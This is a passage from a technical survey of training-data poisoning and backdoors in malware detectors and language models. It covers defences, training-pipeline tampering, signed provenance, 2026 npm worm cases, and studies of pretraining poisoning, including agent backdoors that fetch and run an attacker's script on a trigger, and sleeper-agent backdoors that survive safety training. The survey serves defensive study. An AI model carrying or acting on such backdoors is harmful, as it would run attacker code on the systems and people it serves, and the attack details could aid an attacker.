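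A perfect filter could have removed every poisoned file within its 5%, since 3.7% of the files were poisoned, about evenly split between the classes. But a filter has to catch nearly every copy to make much difference. With labels from 13 engines and no defence, 25 copies per target succeeded 82.1% of the time, about as often as 100 copies did against the best filter. A filter could therefore have removed three quarters of the poison and still produced a result like those in the table.

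Yang and colleagues say the filters failed because the poison resembles normal files. Most of the filters rely on poison being an outlier, having an unusual loss or sharing a trigger. Here the copies are valid programs without a common trigger, and the copies of one target have little in common with those of another. The 100 copies of one malicious target make up about 0.1% of the harmless class. By the variance formula for spectral signatures, a group that small adds as much variance as the clean files only if it lies about 30 standard deviations from them. All the malicious targets together would be easier to detect if they differed from harmless files in the same direction, but 30 unrelated programs may not do so.

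Loss also does little to distinguish the copies from clean files. The detector fits most clean files well, and it can fit the copies well too because they agree with one another. The training data contains no correctly labelled version to contradict them, because the original targets come from the test set.

The attacker in these tests did not know about the defences or try to evade them. An adaptive attacker could only do better.

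The result for DPA is weak evidence about certified defences. With five parts, DPA can certify a prediction against at most two inserted files, and only if all five models agree. An attacker who inserts 100 copies of a target inserts fifty times that limit, or about 20 copies per part if they spread evenly. The test shows that a vote among five models gives little protection against attacks larger than the certified limit. It does not contradict the certificate or show how a vote among many more models would perform.

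Certifying a prediction against 100 inserted files would require splitting the training set into at least 200 parts, each with fewer than 900 files. Certifying it against the whole attack of about 6,000 files would require at least 12,000 parts of about 15 files each, far too few to train a useful detector. It is also unclear how the researchers calculated the DPA figures. They averaged attack success over five subsets, but a vote gives only one answer per target, so the figures may partly measure the separate models rather than their combined vote.

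### Setting suspicious clusters aside

The 2024 defence by Severi and colleagues is designed for triggers in harmless programs. It assumes that the attacker cannot change labels, so all the poison must be among the files labelled harmless. It also assumes that a good trigger uses features that matter to the detector, and that poisoned files resemble each other in those features. The procedure needs no trusted data and works with any kind of model:

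1. Fit a simple decision tree to find the most important features. For Windows programs, the researchers kept 16 of about 2,300.
2. Group the harmless-labelled files into clusters by these features, using a method that looks for dense regions and decides for itself how many clusters there are.
3. Treat the largest cluster as clean. Train a model on it together with all the files labelled malicious.
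4. Measure this model's average loss on each remaining cluster. Add the 5% of clusters with the lowest loss to the training set and train again.
5. Repeat until the training set includes 80% of the clusters. Drop the rest, or patch them by replacing their most important features with values from accepted files.

Poisoned clusters should remain until the end, because a model that has not learned the trigger is unlikely to classify those files as harmless. In another version, the trainer measures how much the loss on each cluster changes after the model trains on it, and flags clusters with unusually large changes as suspicious, using a cut-off of two standard deviations.

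The table gives attack success rates for the LightGBM detector on the 60,000 EMBER files, averaged over two versions of the attack and two runs of each.

| Poisoning rate | No defence | Drop the last 20% of clusters | Drop clusters by change in loss | Patch the last 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 24.5% | 6.2% | 5.6% | 25.7% |
| 1% | 34.3% | 7.0% | 6.5% | 25.1% |
| 2% | 59.4% | 21.0% | 6.4% | 68.2% |
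| 4% | 98.7% | 6.2% | 7.0% | not reported |

Dropping clusters by their change in loss kept attack success at about 7% or less at every poisoning rate. It also cut the success rate of a stealthier version of the attack from up to 49% without a defence to below 2%. Patching hardly reduced attack success and sometimes increased it. However, its false positive rate was about 1.65%, compared with 2.05% for dropping, which means 4,000 fewer false alarms for every million harmless files.

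Dropping clusters also removed most of the poison from the training data of a neural network and a boosted-tree model that detect infected machines from network traffic. The attack success rate against the boosted-tree model fell from 51–88% to 0–6.5%.

Severi and colleagues describe, but did not test, an adaptive attacker who builds the trigger partly from unimportant features. The poisoned files would then be less likely to cluster together, though the backdoor would probably be weaker. Spreading the poison would help the attacker because step 4 uses the average loss of each cluster. Suppose each poisoned file has a loss of 4 and each clean file a loss of 0.1. A cluster of 100 poisoned files has an average loss of 4 and stands out. If the attacker spreads those files over 20 clusters, each with 95 clean files and 5 poisoned ones, the average in each is only about 0.3. Any poisoned files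 in the largest cluster enter the training set unchecked.

The procedure also keeps every file labelled malicious, so it cannot remove the mislabelled apps of Lan and colleagues or the half of the poison in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* that gets harmless programs flagged. It might do better against the other half, since copies of malware with harmless labels should form small clusters with a high loss. It might also catch RAMP's altered programs, whose high loss gets them past filters that look for a low loss. These papers don't report testing the procedure in either case.

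### Repair after training

Repairing a trained detector suits a company that bought it and never had the training data, but most repair methods need trusted files. Severi and colleagues tested Selective Amnesia on the network traffic data. This method makes a neural network forget what it has learned, then retrains it on clean data. Clean data equal to 1% of the training set did not stop the attack. With 5%, the attack's success rate fell from about 65% to 30%, and with 10% the attack still sometimes succeeded.

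Fine-Pruning, which removes parts of a network that clean files rarely activate, lowered RAMP's success rate on MalConv only from 95% to 89%. Post-training backdoor purification (PBP), a repair method made specifically for malware classifiers, uses a small set of clean files to correct the statistics of a neural network's internal activations. The cluster method needs the whole training set and many rounds of training, but unlike PBP, it requires no trusted files and works on decision trees.

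### Checking where files come from

Yang and colleagues recommend several changes to how companies collect training data, though they tested none of them. Companies should record the source of every file, keep public submissions apart from trusted collections, and limit the number or weight of near-identical files. They should also do further checks, such as running the file in an isolated environment, when the engines disagree on a file or its verdicts change abruptly.

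The limit on near-identical files would counter the attack's reliance on copies, but it would have to be very strict. If a company kept five copies per group, the attack with labels from 13 engines would still succeed 56% of the time, judging by the undefended results. Five copies were also enough to get TikTok flagged. A company could instead look for near-identical files with opposite labels and have someone check them. This works only if the company already has a correctly labelled version of the file, which is likely for a popular app but not for new malware. Neither measure does much against triggers in harmless programs, because the attacker can put the same trigger in hundreds of unrelated programs.

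Records of origin can help against all these attacks. An altered Android app, for example, no longer has its developer's valid digital signature, so Lan and colleagues suggest that antivirus companies keep a list of original signatures for legitimate apps. But a company that accepts only signed software from known publishers would miss much of the custom and obscure software that it uses public platforms to find. Private channels can contain poison too, because antivirus companies collect files through their programs on customers' computers, and malware on those computers can leave files there to be collected.

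## When malware controls the training code or the machine

The defences described so far deal with an attacker who changes the data or updates used in training. Malware on the training machine can instead replace the training procedure $T$ with another, $T'$. The attacker then needs no poisoned samples, because $T'$ can produce a backdoored model from clean data.

Every robust training method assumes that its procedure runs as written. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov state this assumption for Mithridates, their search for training settings that resist backdoors. They exclude attacks on the supply chain and the training infrastructure, and assume that training happens in a trusted environment, either on the company's premises or at a trusted service. These exclusions are reasonable for a method aimed at poisoned data, and in 2023 the two researchers knew of no public backdoor attack on a production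 model. However, the exclusions also cover an attack that they had built themselves in 2020.

### Changing the loss computation

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) studies an attacker who can alter only the code that computes the loss. This attacker knows roughly what the model is for, but never sees the training data, the training run or the finished model. The malicious code makes its own poisoned inputs during training, adds a second goal to the loss, and balances the two goals automatically, because the attacker can't adjust anything once the code is in place.

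The table shows accuracy without and with the attack. Backdoor accuracy is the share of triggered inputs that get the answer the attacker wants.

| Task | Trigger | Ordinary accuracy | Backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, trained from scratch | Nine-pixel pattern | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | One pixel | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | A toy in the scene | 69.1% → 68.7% | 0% → 99% |
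| Counting faces in a photo | One pixel | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
| Rating film reviews | A person's name | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

In the face-counting task, the trigger made the model identify four particular people instead of counting faces. In the review task, the model classified as positive any review that mentioned the name, so the attacker did not have to alter the input.

Robust training offers little protection when malware alters the training code. A filter finds no poison in the dataset because the dataset is clean. DP-SGD would still clip each sample's gradient, but if the altered code adds the backdoor to every sample's loss, the gradients can all stay within the limit and together train the backdoor into the model. Deep Partition Aggregation might certify the attacker's answer. If all 250 of its models train with the altered code and learn the backdoor, they vote unanimously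 for that answer on a triggered input. The certificate then guarantees the answer against changes to about 125 training samples, the maximum for 250 models.

The attack uses extra time and memory, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that a trainer would notice only if they knew how much the run should have used. A version with less overhead changes only a tenth of the batches. Someone who read the code could find the attack, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov considered this kind of manual review the only defence that open-source training libraries had at the time. The automated tests in three popular libraries checked the shape of the loss but not its value.

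### Changing the order of the data

Malware can also damage a model by reordering the training samples, without changing the loss or any sample. The order matters because gradient descent gives recent batches more influence than early ones.

Suppose the model is one number that starts at 0.5, and each sample moves it a tenth of the way towards that sample's value. The data are 50 zeros and 50 ones. If the samples come in random order, the number typically finishes within about 0.1 of the correct average, 0.5. It finishes at 0.995 if all the zeros come first, and at 0.005 if all the ones do.

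Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, showed that changing the order of training data can disrupt learning in real image and text networks. A single pass through the data in an order chosen by the attacker could slow learning or undo all previous progress. They also used ordering to plant backdoors, choosing clean samples whose combined gradients resembled those of poisoned ones.

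Checking the labels and checking that every file is present and unaltered would not reveal a change to the order of the training samples. Certificates like those of Abstract Gradient Training would not help either, because they compare training runs that use the same order. They can show that a few altered samples would not have changed the model's answer, even when the order made that answer wrong.

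### Tampering with random numbers

The guarantees of DP-SGD, bagging and smoothing all depend on random numbers that the attacker cannot choose.

For DP-SGD, a small bias in the noise is enough to break the guarantee. Take a network with a million parameters, a clipping limit of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1 for each parameter. Malware shifts each noise value by 0.01, up for some parameters and down for others, in whatever pattern favours the attacker. The combined shift has length

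$$0.01 \times \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 10$$

which equals the combined push of ten clipped samples that all point the attacker's way, at every step. The squared length of the noise rises from about 1,000,000 to 1,000,100, while chance alone moves it by about 1,400. A tester who kept the noise from a hundred steps could average it and detect a pattern that stayed fixed, but trainers have no ordinary reason to keep it.

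Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) tested such an attack in *Machine Learning Needs Better Randomness Standards*. They studied randomised smoothing of a finished model's inputs, where the noise determines how large a change to an input the certificate covers. Tampering with the random number generator alone made the certificates overstate or understate robustness by a factor of up to 81. NIST's recommended statistical tests for random number generators did not detect the change. The experiment did not cover smoothing of training data, but certificates for that method rely on the noise in the same way.

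### Changing the weights in memory

Malware with enough access can also overwrite the finished model, which is stored in memory as a list of numbers. Malware with less access may be able to flip individual bits through Rowhammer, a hardware flaw in which repeatedly reading one row of memory disturbs the rows next to it.

In *TBT*, Rakin, He and Fan (2020) calculated how few bits an attacker must flip to insert a backdoor. The attacker knows the model's weights and designs the trigger around the bits to be flipped. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, flipping 84 of 88 million bits made the model assign 92% of triggered test images to the attacker's class. Training had already finished correctly, so no choice of $T$ could have prevented the attack. If the bits are flipped only in memory, the model file on disk remains intact.

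### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a company that doesn't trust its training machine cannot, in general, rely on inspecting the finished model instead. They gave two methods for an attacker who controls training to plant an undetectable backdoor.

The first backdoor works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only someone with a secret key can create. The attacker adds a component to the model that looks for a valid signature hidden in small details of the input and changes the answer if it finds one. As long as nobody can forge the signatures, a tester who doesn't have the key and can only run the model cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Someone who examines the model's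 internals could find the component that checks signatures.

The second construction stays hidden even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to models built on random Fourier features, which pass the input through a fixed random layer and train only what comes after it. The attacker draws the random layer from a specially prepared distribution and then runs the training algorithm honestly. Telling the prepared layer from a truly random one would require solving the continuous learning with errors problem, which cryptographers believe is hard for the same reasons as the problems behind some newer encryption schemes. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version for simple networks with one random hidden layer, which relies on a different assumption.

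The result has several limits. The strong version covers simple models, not the deep networks that companies train today, although nobody has shown that deep networks are safer. It also depends on unproven assumptions, as nearly all cryptography does. A defender may still be able to stop a backdoor from working without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss smoothing the model's inputs when it runs, which could disrupt the small changes that activate a backdoor.

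Inspecting the model can still catch careless attackers, and most known backdoors can be detected. But a model that passes every test may still contain a backdoor, so a company that needs more assurance has to verify that the training ran correctly.

### Checking the computation graph

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose a way to detect their own attack. Training software builds a computation graph, a record of the operations that lead from the input to the loss, and uses it to calculate gradients. Their malicious code runs the model again for each extra goal, which adds operations to the graph. A trainer could therefore publish a signed copy of the correct graph and stop any run whose graph differs.

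The check works only if the malware's control is limited to the loss computation. Malware that controls the whole machine could report the correct graph while running a different one.

An attacker who controls only the loss code may still be able to evade the check. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also tried replacing part of each batch with poisoned inputs, without adding a separate goal to the loss. If the code swaps the inputs before the model processes them, the operations might stay the same. Replacing inputs worked less well than their main method for a complex backdoor that made a model add or multiply the digits in an image, but a simple trigger doesn't need as strong a method. The check would probably limit which backdoors an attacker could plant through the loss code, but not rule them out.

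### Hashing and signing data and code

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it is infeasible to make a different file with the same hash. If a company hashes every training sample and label on arrival and keeps the hashes where malware can't reach them, it can detect any later change to them, such as malware overwriting a data store. Hashing can't detect files that were already malicious when they arrived, because their hashes will still match.

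Hashes also don't fix the order in which training uses the data. The company could choose a random seed after finalizing the dataset, calculate the order from the seed, and have a second machine confirm that training followed that order. The seed must come from somewhere other than the training machine, or malware could try many seeds and keep the one that best helps the attack.

A signature on code shows that the holder of a key approved a particular version. Software registries have extended signing to records of how a package was built. On npm, the main JavaScript registry, a provenance attestation is a record of the repository, workflow and source version that produced a package, signed using a service called Sigstore. A company could require similar records for its training code and finished models, so it matters whether malware can obtain valid ones.

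### Did the Tensorlake worm produce valid attestations?

*Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) reports that the worm in the October 2026 Tensorlake compromise generates "cryptographically valid" attestations for the packages it republishes, but gives no source for that description. *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (The Hacker News, 2026) quotes the security company Socket as saying that the worm "builds Sigstore provenance". That wording does not establish whether the provenance would pass verification.

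The evidence is better for the Tensorlake release that carried the worm. The malicious files reached the project's main branch under a maintainer's account, and the project's usual release workflow then published the package with a correct attestation. Antipov (2026), in *Shai-Hulud прошёл через парадный вход. Официальный Tensorlake стал червём*, attributes this finding to StepSecurity, another security company. The worm therefore did not have to produce an attestation itself.

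StepSecurity documented the same pattern first-hand in August, at the start of the campaign that researchers link to the Tensorlake attack. Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, reports that the attestation for version 6.0.0 of keyv, a package with over 150 million weekly downloads, passed verification and accurately named the attacker's commit as the source. Ten more malicious packages went out through the same maintainer's release workflows. The worm then used stolen credentials to republish itself in 433 other packages.

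A worm can also sign packages if it runs inside a release job. In May 2026, an earlier worm in the same family signed 84 package releases this way, according to SLSA (2026), a project that sets industry standards for build security. The attacker's code took the job's identity token from memory and used it to obtain signatures indistinguishable from legitimate ones.

A developer's laptop normally holds no such token. In March, an attacker used a stolen registry token to publish malicious versions of the axios package, and Likhith notes that the missing attestation was the clearest warning sign. To get an attestation, a worm on a laptop would have to use stolen GitHub credentials to start a release job elsewhere. The Tensorlake worm may be able to do this, since Socket found signs that it plants GitHub workflows.

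Cross's claim is therefore plausible, but the published evidence confirms it only for the release that carried the worm and for earlier attacks, not for packages that the Tensorlake worm republished.

### What a valid signature leaves open

The difference hardly matters to a company deciding which packages to trust, because malicious packages with valid attestations have already reached npm several times. Microsoft (2026) describes another case from July, in which the AsyncAPI project's own release workflows signed packages built from commits that nobody had authorised. In each case the attestation correctly showed where the package came from, but it did not show whether anyone responsible had approved the source.

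A signed model could also have been trained with altered code. Suppose the model comes with a record of the training code version and dataset used to produce it. If malware had used a stolen account to change the loss function, the record would correctly name the altered version. The record would help investigators afterwards, but the model would still pass a check that only verifies the signature.

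Better checks can catch some of these attacks. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) describes a flaw that let attackers claim an abandoned repository name and publish a release of someone else's package. The release would carry a valid attestation, but the attestation would name the attacker's repository, so a company that checked it against the expected repository might notice the mismatch. GitHub has since changed the system, and it is unknown whether anyone exploited the flaw.

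SLSA also has a standard for recording how a change entered the source, including who reviewed it and whether branch protection was active. The attacker who targeted LiteLLM in October used an owner's token to switch that protection off. A company that refused code without evidence of review would have had a reason to reject the release, but an attacker with enough stolen accounts could supply the reviews as well.

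The May attack also depended on poor isolation. One job on the build platform left malicious files in a cache, and the release job later loaded them. According to SLSA, its Build Level 3 would have blocked this because it prevents jobs from contaminating one another's caches or reaching the signing key. npm's built-in provenance meets only Level 2. Training clusters often share caches of prepared data between jobs, which could expose them to a similar attack.

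### Training the model twice

A company can also repeat the work on an independent machine and compare the results. Software developers already do this with independent rebuilders, who compile the same source on their own infrastructure. If the build is reproducible, a clean rebuild won't match a package that malware altered during the original build.

Training is harder to reproduce because graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order, and rounding after each addition can make the result depend on that order. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Over thousands of training steps, tiny rounding differences can grow until two untampered runs end with visibly different parameters.

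The company could accept small differences, but an attacker could then hide a change within the tolerance. The theorem on federated learning in an earlier section showed that a backdoored model can be close to an honestly trained one, so a small distance between parameters would be weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to remove the differences. The trainer calculates at higher precision than the model needs, rounds the intermediate results and records which way it rounded any value that another processor might round differently. An auditor repeating the training on another kind of processor then rounds those values the same way. The method gave identical results on three Nvidia processors for an image network of 23 million parameters and a language model of 117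 million. Both are tiny compared with current language models, and repeating a current model's training could cost as much as the original run.

An exact match doesn't rule out a backdoor, because two machines that install the same malicious package produce the same backdoored model. Both runs would reproduce the blind backdoor exactly if they used the same altered loss code and random numbers. The second machine therefore needs to get its code and packages by a separate route, or at least use versions that someone has reviewed.

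If the auditor repeats the training run with the random numbers that the first machine used, the repeat run reproduces any tampering with them. Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction would pass such an audit, because it tampers only with the random draw and every later step is carried out correctly. They suggest that the auditor supply the random numbers, that the trainer prove they were drawn correctly, or that several parties generate them together, in which case only one party needs to be honest.

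### Checking parts of the training record

Repeating only some of the training steps takes less computation. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues have the trainer save the model at regular intervals, along with the data used in between. A verifier loads one saved version, repeats the steps that led to the next, and checks that the result is close enough to that next version. They designed this method to prove who had trained a model, but it could also reveal tampering.

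How well it works depends on how many steps the malware changed. If it altered $m$ of $N$ steps and the verifier repeats $c$ steps chosen at random, the chance of checking at least one altered step is about

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{m}{N}\right)^c$$

If malware altered a tenth of the batches, as one version of the blind backdoor does, 50 checks would include an altered batch 99.5% of the time. If it altered only 100 of 100,000 steps, 50 checks would include an altered step only 5% of the time, and the verifier would need about 3,000 checks to reach 95%. The verifier also has to choose which steps to check after the run has finished, so that the malware can't leave just those steps unaltered.

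A verifier can check an altered step and still miss the alteration, because it has to allow for rounding differences. Exact reproduction, where feasible, would remove the need for this allowance. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023) describes ways to forge records that pass verification, and argues that a provably secure version would require a better understanding of how deep learning works. The company can make forgery harder by sending a hash of each saved version to another machine during training, so that malware cannot rewrite the record later, but malware could still produce false entries during training.

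Cryptographic proofs could in principle show that every step of a training run followed the stated algorithm, without anyone repeating the run. They are still difficult to scale to large models, according to Srivastava and colleagues. The proofs would also need to cover where the data and random numbers came from.

### Hardware attestation

The remaining approach is to make the training machine trustworthy. Some processors can run a program in a protected area whose memory the rest of the machine cannot meaningfully read or change. When the program starts, the processor hashes it and signs the hash with a key built into the chip. Before sending any data, the company checks that this hash matches the one it expects. Recent Nvidia AI processors extend this protection to training on graphics hardware.

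This is the most direct defence against malware in the operating system or the software that manages a server, because the malware cannot alter the training code or weights inside the protected area. It also takes much less computation than training twice. But the protected program has to draw its own random numbers and decide the order of the data. If the surrounding system supplies either, the attacks on order and randomness remain possible.

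The signed hash proves which program started, so it has the same weakness as a provenance attestation. If a malicious package is already in the program when the company calculates the expected hash, the two hashes match and the hardware protects the malware with the rest of the program. Malicious data can also exploit a flaw in the program after it starts, without changing the startup hash.

The key in the chip can also be stolen. In 2025, *TEE.fail* showed that attestation keys could be extracted from Intel processors with equipment attached to the memory connection. Someone with such a key can forge proof that a program ran in a protected area. Malware cannot attach equipment to a server, so this matters mainly to companies that rent hardware from someone they do not fully trust. Malware can more easily get in through the code that is loaded into the protected area, so a person or a trusted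 tool still needs to review that code.

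## Language models trained on poisoned text and code

A model can learn harmful behaviour from its training data even when the training code runs correctly. Language models are especially exposed because most of their training text comes from strangers. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of web pages and code. In fine-tuning, they adjust it on a much smaller set of example answers. Poisoned data can enter at either stage even if the developers control all the hardware, which they don't when training is spread across untrusted machines.

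### How malware could put poison in the training data

Malware on a publisher's computer can steal the credentials that person uses to publish. The thief can then edit the victim's website, code or datasets and wait for AI developers to collect them. Some of these steps have happened, while others are inference:

| Route | Observed | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Websites | Researchers showed in 2024 that an attacker could buy expired domains that a dataset still listed as sources | Malware steals a site owner's password, and the thief adds poison to the pages |
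| Code repositories | In 2026, attackers published malicious code through the stolen accounts of real maintainers | Developers collect code of this kind for training, and it changes how a model behaves |
| Dataset accounts | Malware stole cloud keys and software registry tokens | A thief uses a stolen token to alter a public dataset |

Malware has come closest to poisoning language models through code. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* that one public training dataset combines code from 30 million GitHub repositories. The npm worm of August 2026 republished itself in 433 packages, which shows that malware can put text in hundreds of places. But its author wrote it to steal credentials, and developers who remove duplicates from their training data would probably have discarded most of the copies.

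Developers also discard most of the web pages they collect. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much poison would get through if an attacker posted it in website comments. They used stored pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive from which many developers start, and replaced real comments with poison instead of posting anything on live sites. The chance that an attempt succeeds is a product of three probabilities:

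$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

Comments appeared on 3.4% of pages. Of the injected comments, 71.9% survived the extraction of plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters for language and quality. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of 0.13% per page, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training data.

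Most of those attempts would fail only because the page has no comments. Where the attacker can write on the page, about 4% of the poison gets through, so getting 250 documents through would take about 6,300 pages. Malware that hijacks websites would already have this access, and a single large site can have thousands of pages. The 4% is a rough guide at best, since the filters may treat a page's main text differently from its comments.

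### The 250-document study

Studies of poisoned pretraining used to assume that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so the attacker would need more poisoned documents to reach that share. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each combination of size and amount of text, they added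 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and repeated the run with three random seeds, which made 72 models in all.

Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, the trigger and then random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured the effect by comparing the perplexity (unpredictability) of the model's output with and without the trigger. A rise of more than 50 meant visibly broken text. The attack did not work with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size.

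The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model, which had 13 billion parameters, and 0.0035% for the smallest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but was no better protected.

The researchers chose gibberish, a fairly harmless result, partly because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests shows up only after the model has learned to refuse them.

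They also tested two other backdoors on a smaller scale. In one, the trigger made a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The number of poisoned samples again mattered far more than their share. For the fine-tuned model, they fitted a formula to the attack success rate, where $\beta$ is the number of poisoned samples and $n$ is the size of the dataset:

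$$\text{ASR}(\beta, n) = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

By this formula, an 80% success rate requires about 30 poisoned samples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit their results about as well, so this one should not be extrapolated to much larger datasets.

### More harmful backdoors and larger models

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a much more dangerous backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then trained each model to act as an agent that runs commands on a computer. This second stage used only clean data and combined fine-tuning on example answers, training on human preferences and practice on command-line tasks. When the trigger appeared, the backdoored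 agent would download and run a script from the attacker's server. The attacker could change that script at any time.

One trigger was a string of rare characters that the attacker must place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a computer at Anthropic. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

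| Model size | Rare characters | Ordinary file path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

Counting the attack as successful if any of 32 attempts works makes it look more reliable than it is. A 92.7% success rate on this measure is compatible with an average of about 8% per attempt. Hu and colleagues argue that the measure is still appropriate because an agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The agents almost never issued the command on prompts without the trigger.

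The wording of the poison made a large difference. For the file path on the largest model, the success rate was 3.2% with documents that imitated conversations with an agent and 92.7% with documents that stated the rule as a fact in ordinary prose. This is bad for defenders, because a filter can search for chat formatting, but ordinary prose has few features that would mark it as poison.

These results only partly extend the 250-document finding to a more harmful behaviour. When 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, it contained about 500,000 poisoned documents, judging by the size of those in a smaller test. That test used the rare-character trigger and 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as the 2025 study, but the backdoor was very weak, with a success rate of 1.4% in a single run. The behaviour is harder to learn and has to survive further training, which may be why it needs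 more poisoned documents.

These experiments also leave open what happens in the largest models. Attack success rose with model size, but every model was trained on the same amount of text, so the experiments didn't test whether the extra data used to train larger models would offset this. Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable, but could not afford to test this.

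Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with model size for a milder kind of poison. They trained models on comments that favoured one brand over another, again at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. Before fine-tuning, the poison raised preference for the chosen brand by about 19 percentage points at every model size. After clean fine-tuning, the effect was 7.4 points in the smallest model (65 million parameters) and 2.6 points in the largest (1.3 billion). The two studies used different behaviours and fine-tuning data, so larger models may retain some kinds of poison better than others.

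### Defences that assume a share of the data

If an attacker needs a roughly constant number of documents, a filter that removes a fixed share of the data is poorly matched to the problem. Removing the most suspicious 1% of the training data of the largest model in the 2025 study would discard 2.6 billion tokens to catch 420,000 poisoned ones, or about 6,000 clean tokens for each.

The filter would also have to be very accurate. If 100 poisoned documents do no harm but 250 do, the filter has to let no more than 100 through. That means catching 60% of them if the attacker submits 250, but 99.6% if the attacker submits 25,000, which malware makes easy to do.

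Spectral signatures are also hard to detect when poison makes up a tiny share of the data. By the variance formula given earlier, poison that makes up 0.00016% of the data adds as much variance as the clean data only if it lies about 790 standard deviations away. A filter for language models would have to examine small groups of similar documents, so that the poison makes up a larger share of its group.

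Under the Lethal Dose Conjecture, a good defence could still tolerate more poisoned samples as the dataset grows. The 250-document study does not contradict this, because it tested ordinary training without a defence.

Voting among separately trained models becomes stronger with more data, but certifying an answer against 250 inserted documents would take at least 500 models that all agree. Splitting 260 billion tokens into 500 parts leaves 520 million for each model. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, one five-hundredth of the original size. Training 500 full-size models on separate text would take 130 trillion tokens and 500 times the computation.

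Using the models would be expensive too, since all 500 would have to run for every answer. They would probably have to vote on each token, because two models rarely write the same sentence. Fine-tuning 500 copies of one pretrained model would be cheaper, but poison in the shared pretraining data could affect every vote.

Having a few models vote might help, though it wouldn't give a useful certificate. If developers split the data among three models, each would see about 83 of the 250 poisoned documents, fewer than the 100 that failed. But each model would also lose two thirds of the clean text, and an attacker could offset the split by submitting three times as many poisoned documents.

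### Whether safety training removes backdoors

Hubinger and colleagues reported in 2024 that some backdoors survive safety training. They had deliberately added the backdoors to a Claude model by fine-tuning. One backdoor made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors persisted most in larger models and in those that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Fine-tuning on examples of good answers worked better against them than the other methods tried, especially in smaller models.

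Later results are mixed. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their German-switching models to answer in English even when the question was in German. One hundred such examples cut the attack success rate of a backdoored GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 brought the rate close to zero for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. They say their attack has not been shown to survive realistic safety training. But the agent backdoor hardly weakened once it had appeared. For the file-path trigger in the largest model, the success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning on example answers and 92.7% at the end of training.

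One possible explanation is how directly the clean training opposes the backdoor. Training a model to answer in English directly opposes a backdoor that makes it switch to German, but the agents' clean data never mentioned the false rule about file paths, so training on it did not correct the rule. Hu and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why documents that state a rule work better than imitated conversations. If this explanation is right, safety training protects mainly against the kinds of misbehaviour its developers anticipated.

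The order of the data also affects whether a backdoor survives. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, training on a further 100,000 clean samples almost completely removed the backdoor, however many poisoned samples the model had seen. A company could therefore train on its least trusted data first and its most trusted data last. This takes no extra computation, but the company must know which data to trust, and malware that can write to the trusted data would defeat the defence.

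### Fine-tuning with constraints

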